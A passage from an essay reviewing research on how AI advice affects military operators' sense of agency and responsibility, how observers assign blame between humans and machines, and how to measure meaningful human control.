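
### Cadets as drone operators

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Caspar and colleagues, 2025) used a task with higher fictional stakes than the rectangle task, where a student's mistake harms nobody. In this study from the Belgian Royal Military Academy, cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, depending on whether enemies were present and how great the risk of collateral damage was. They did this in three blocks, one without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. Only some trials posed a moral conflict.

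The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, which suggests that making the advice more cautious would not by itself keep operators feeling responsible.

The experimenters also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Psychologists often measure this indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result, because people tend to judge the interval as shorter when they feel in control. Measured indirectly, the cadets' sense of agency was stronger in morally difficult trials. This result compares types of trial, whereas the drop in reported responsibility compares working with and without AI, so a cadet can feel more in control in hard trials than in easy ones and still feel less responsible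 in both when using AI.

Lower reported responsibility may be accurate, since a cadet who took the AI's advice into account did have help with the decision. It would be more worrying if cadets who felt less responsible also looked less carefully at the evidence, but the reported findings do not establish such a link. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and Caspar, 2024) had earlier presented a method for testing how autonomous systems affect agency and moral decisions.

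Military life may affect the implicit measure even when no machine is involved. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* compared junior cadets with civilians. The civilians' time estimates suggested less agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely, while the cadets' estimates suggested low agency in both situations. The study attributes the difference to the military environment because the civilians' results did not depend on how well suited they thought they were to military life. However, it did not randomly assign people to that environment.

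*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a later study, found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when disobeying orders, even to help someone. The orders in that study came from people, whereas software gives advice that an operator may refuse. But if a unit treats following the software as the default, refusing a recommendation may feel a little like disobedience to a young officer. An experiment could test this by having a commander tell one group of cadets that he expects them to follow the software and another that he expects them to question it.

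### Whom observers blame

Much of the research on blame uses invented stories, in which an experimenter can change one detail at a time. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* presented people in the United States, Japan and Germany with a case based on Robert Sparrow's, in which an autonomous weapon bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Contrary to Sparrow's view, participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused people who worked with such a system. However, the weapon in this case attacks deliberately, not by mistake, so the result may not carry over to software that misidentifies a target, for example by classifying a bakery as a drone depot.

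*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) described a choice between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which would endanger a child, and cancelling the strike, which would risk a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Participants applied the same standards to all three, and more than 80 per cent said that the strike should go ahead. But they blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, and this difference was weaker for the machines. One explanation is that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command whose approval justified launching the strike, but did not extend that justification to a machine.

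However, the pilot was overruling people. Research on cars and medicine comes closer to addressing what happens when someone overrules a machine or fails to.

Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about fatal accidents in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had, they put less of the blame on the machine. The bakery strike is similar, because the software ranked the wrong building first and the lieutenant could have corrected the error. If observers react as the participants did, they would put more of the blame on her, making her a moral crumple zone.

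This seems to conflict with the finding that people partly excuse humans who work with an autonomous weapon, but the stories differ in how much control the person had. Sparrow's weapon makes its own decision, whereas the driver had a last chance to prevent the crash. When armed forces stress that a person approves every strike, they may therefore be directing the public's blame towards that person.

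In an experiment reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose decision to accept or reject an AI's advice had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard treatment, accepting the advice protected the doctor compared with rejecting it. When it recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard care brought no comparable protection.

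Overriding a machine can thus increase blame, at least when its advice matches normal practice. An officer who expects the same reaction from an inquiry has a reason to accept advice he doubts. Michael Hay described a similar incentive for commanders to defer. But the participants were members of the public judging doctors. A military board might have stricter rules about independent checks, and would probably ask what else the officer could have looked at.

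Inquiries tend to combine questions about causality, blame and foreseeability, but observers can also answer them separately. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines each judgement separately in chains of events involving AI. Asking only who was "responsible" would hide differences between these judgements. In the bakery case, for example, an observer could think that an Italian analyst's neglect helped cause the deaths but that he could not have foreseen this particular strike.

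### Two AI advisers and a delayed result

When several AI tools contribute to one decision, even the person using them may blame the wrong one. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. A player commanded five aircraft and had to protect one aircraft carrier while attacking another. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack. The player made a decision about once a minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds for each, and saw the final result only at the end. The analysis covered 26 people, who played six games each.

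The timing of the defence strongly affected the score. Players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them immediately and in a group. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet after bad games, players who had attacked early often delayed their attack in the next game, even when they left their defence unchanged. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong decision and the wrong adviser.

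Players paid some attention to the defence. Those who had defended as the adviser recommended often changed strategy after a bad game. But after heavy losses, players tended to become more cautious, although the best-scoring defence was fairly risky. The difference between their reactions to big wins and to big losses was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.043), and the test pooled several games from each player, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

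Such mistakes were easy to make because, by the end of a game, a player had made up to seven decisions with advice from two sources and could not tell from a single score which source had caused a poor result. The display also showed every negative score as zero, so a narrow defeat looked the same as a heavy one. The experimenters also used poorly trained advisers in the easy games and well-trained ones in the harder games, so players often scored well with bad advice and badly with better advice.

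The evidence that players blamed the wrong adviser is indirect. Parakh and Feigh inferred this from changes in play and did not analyse the explanations players gave in questionnaires. Delaying the attack could also have been a sensible precaution, because both tasks drew on the same five aircraft and players could still use any they held back for defence. The best strategy was only the one that had scored best in these games, and a player who departed from the advice soon faced a different situation with different recommendations.

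The problem could be harder for a targeting cell that uses a chain of tools. If the first tool mislabels a truck, the unit may not learn of the error until weeks after the strike. Staff may remember the final tool best because it was last on the screen, and stop trusting it while still accepting labels from the first. To correct the right tool, they would need a record of what each one recommended and what information it had at the time.

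### Using the measures without confusing them

An operator can have little causal influence on an outcome but still feel very guilty and attract most of the public's blame. Each of these can change without the others. For example, better software may reduce operators' influence without changing how newspapers describe them. *Rethinking personhood and agency* also distinguishes the responsibility people feel or assign from the responsibility they should feel or assign, which surveys cannot determine.

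None of these quantities determines legal liability. Suppose the lieutenant had accepted 499 of the machine's last 500 recommendations. Her causal share might be tiny, but she could still have breached her duty by not opening the camera feed. The low share might even count against her, because habitually approving recommendations without checking them would produce one. A high share would not prove her liable either, since she might have had good reasons each time she departed from the advice.

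The model could still help an investigator find out why her influence was so small. The calculated share is what she could have contributed if she had used all her information well, and the measured share is what she did contribute. If the calculated share were 50 per cent and the measured share 2 per cent, she probably had useful evidence and neglected it. If both were 2 per cent, the army had given her the authority to decide but very little useful information, and more of the blame would belong to whoever designed her job. This comparison would require figures on how reliable the camera, the software and the lieutenant were, which few units are likely to have.

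Armed forces should be more cautious about setting a minimum human share as proof of meaningful human control, because operators could reach it by rejecting good recommendations at random. A unit could instead report the share with the proportion of deliberately planted errors its operators catch. An operator who overrules only two in 1,000 real recommendations but catches nine in ten planted errors is probably checking properly, and her low share would then mostly reflect good software.
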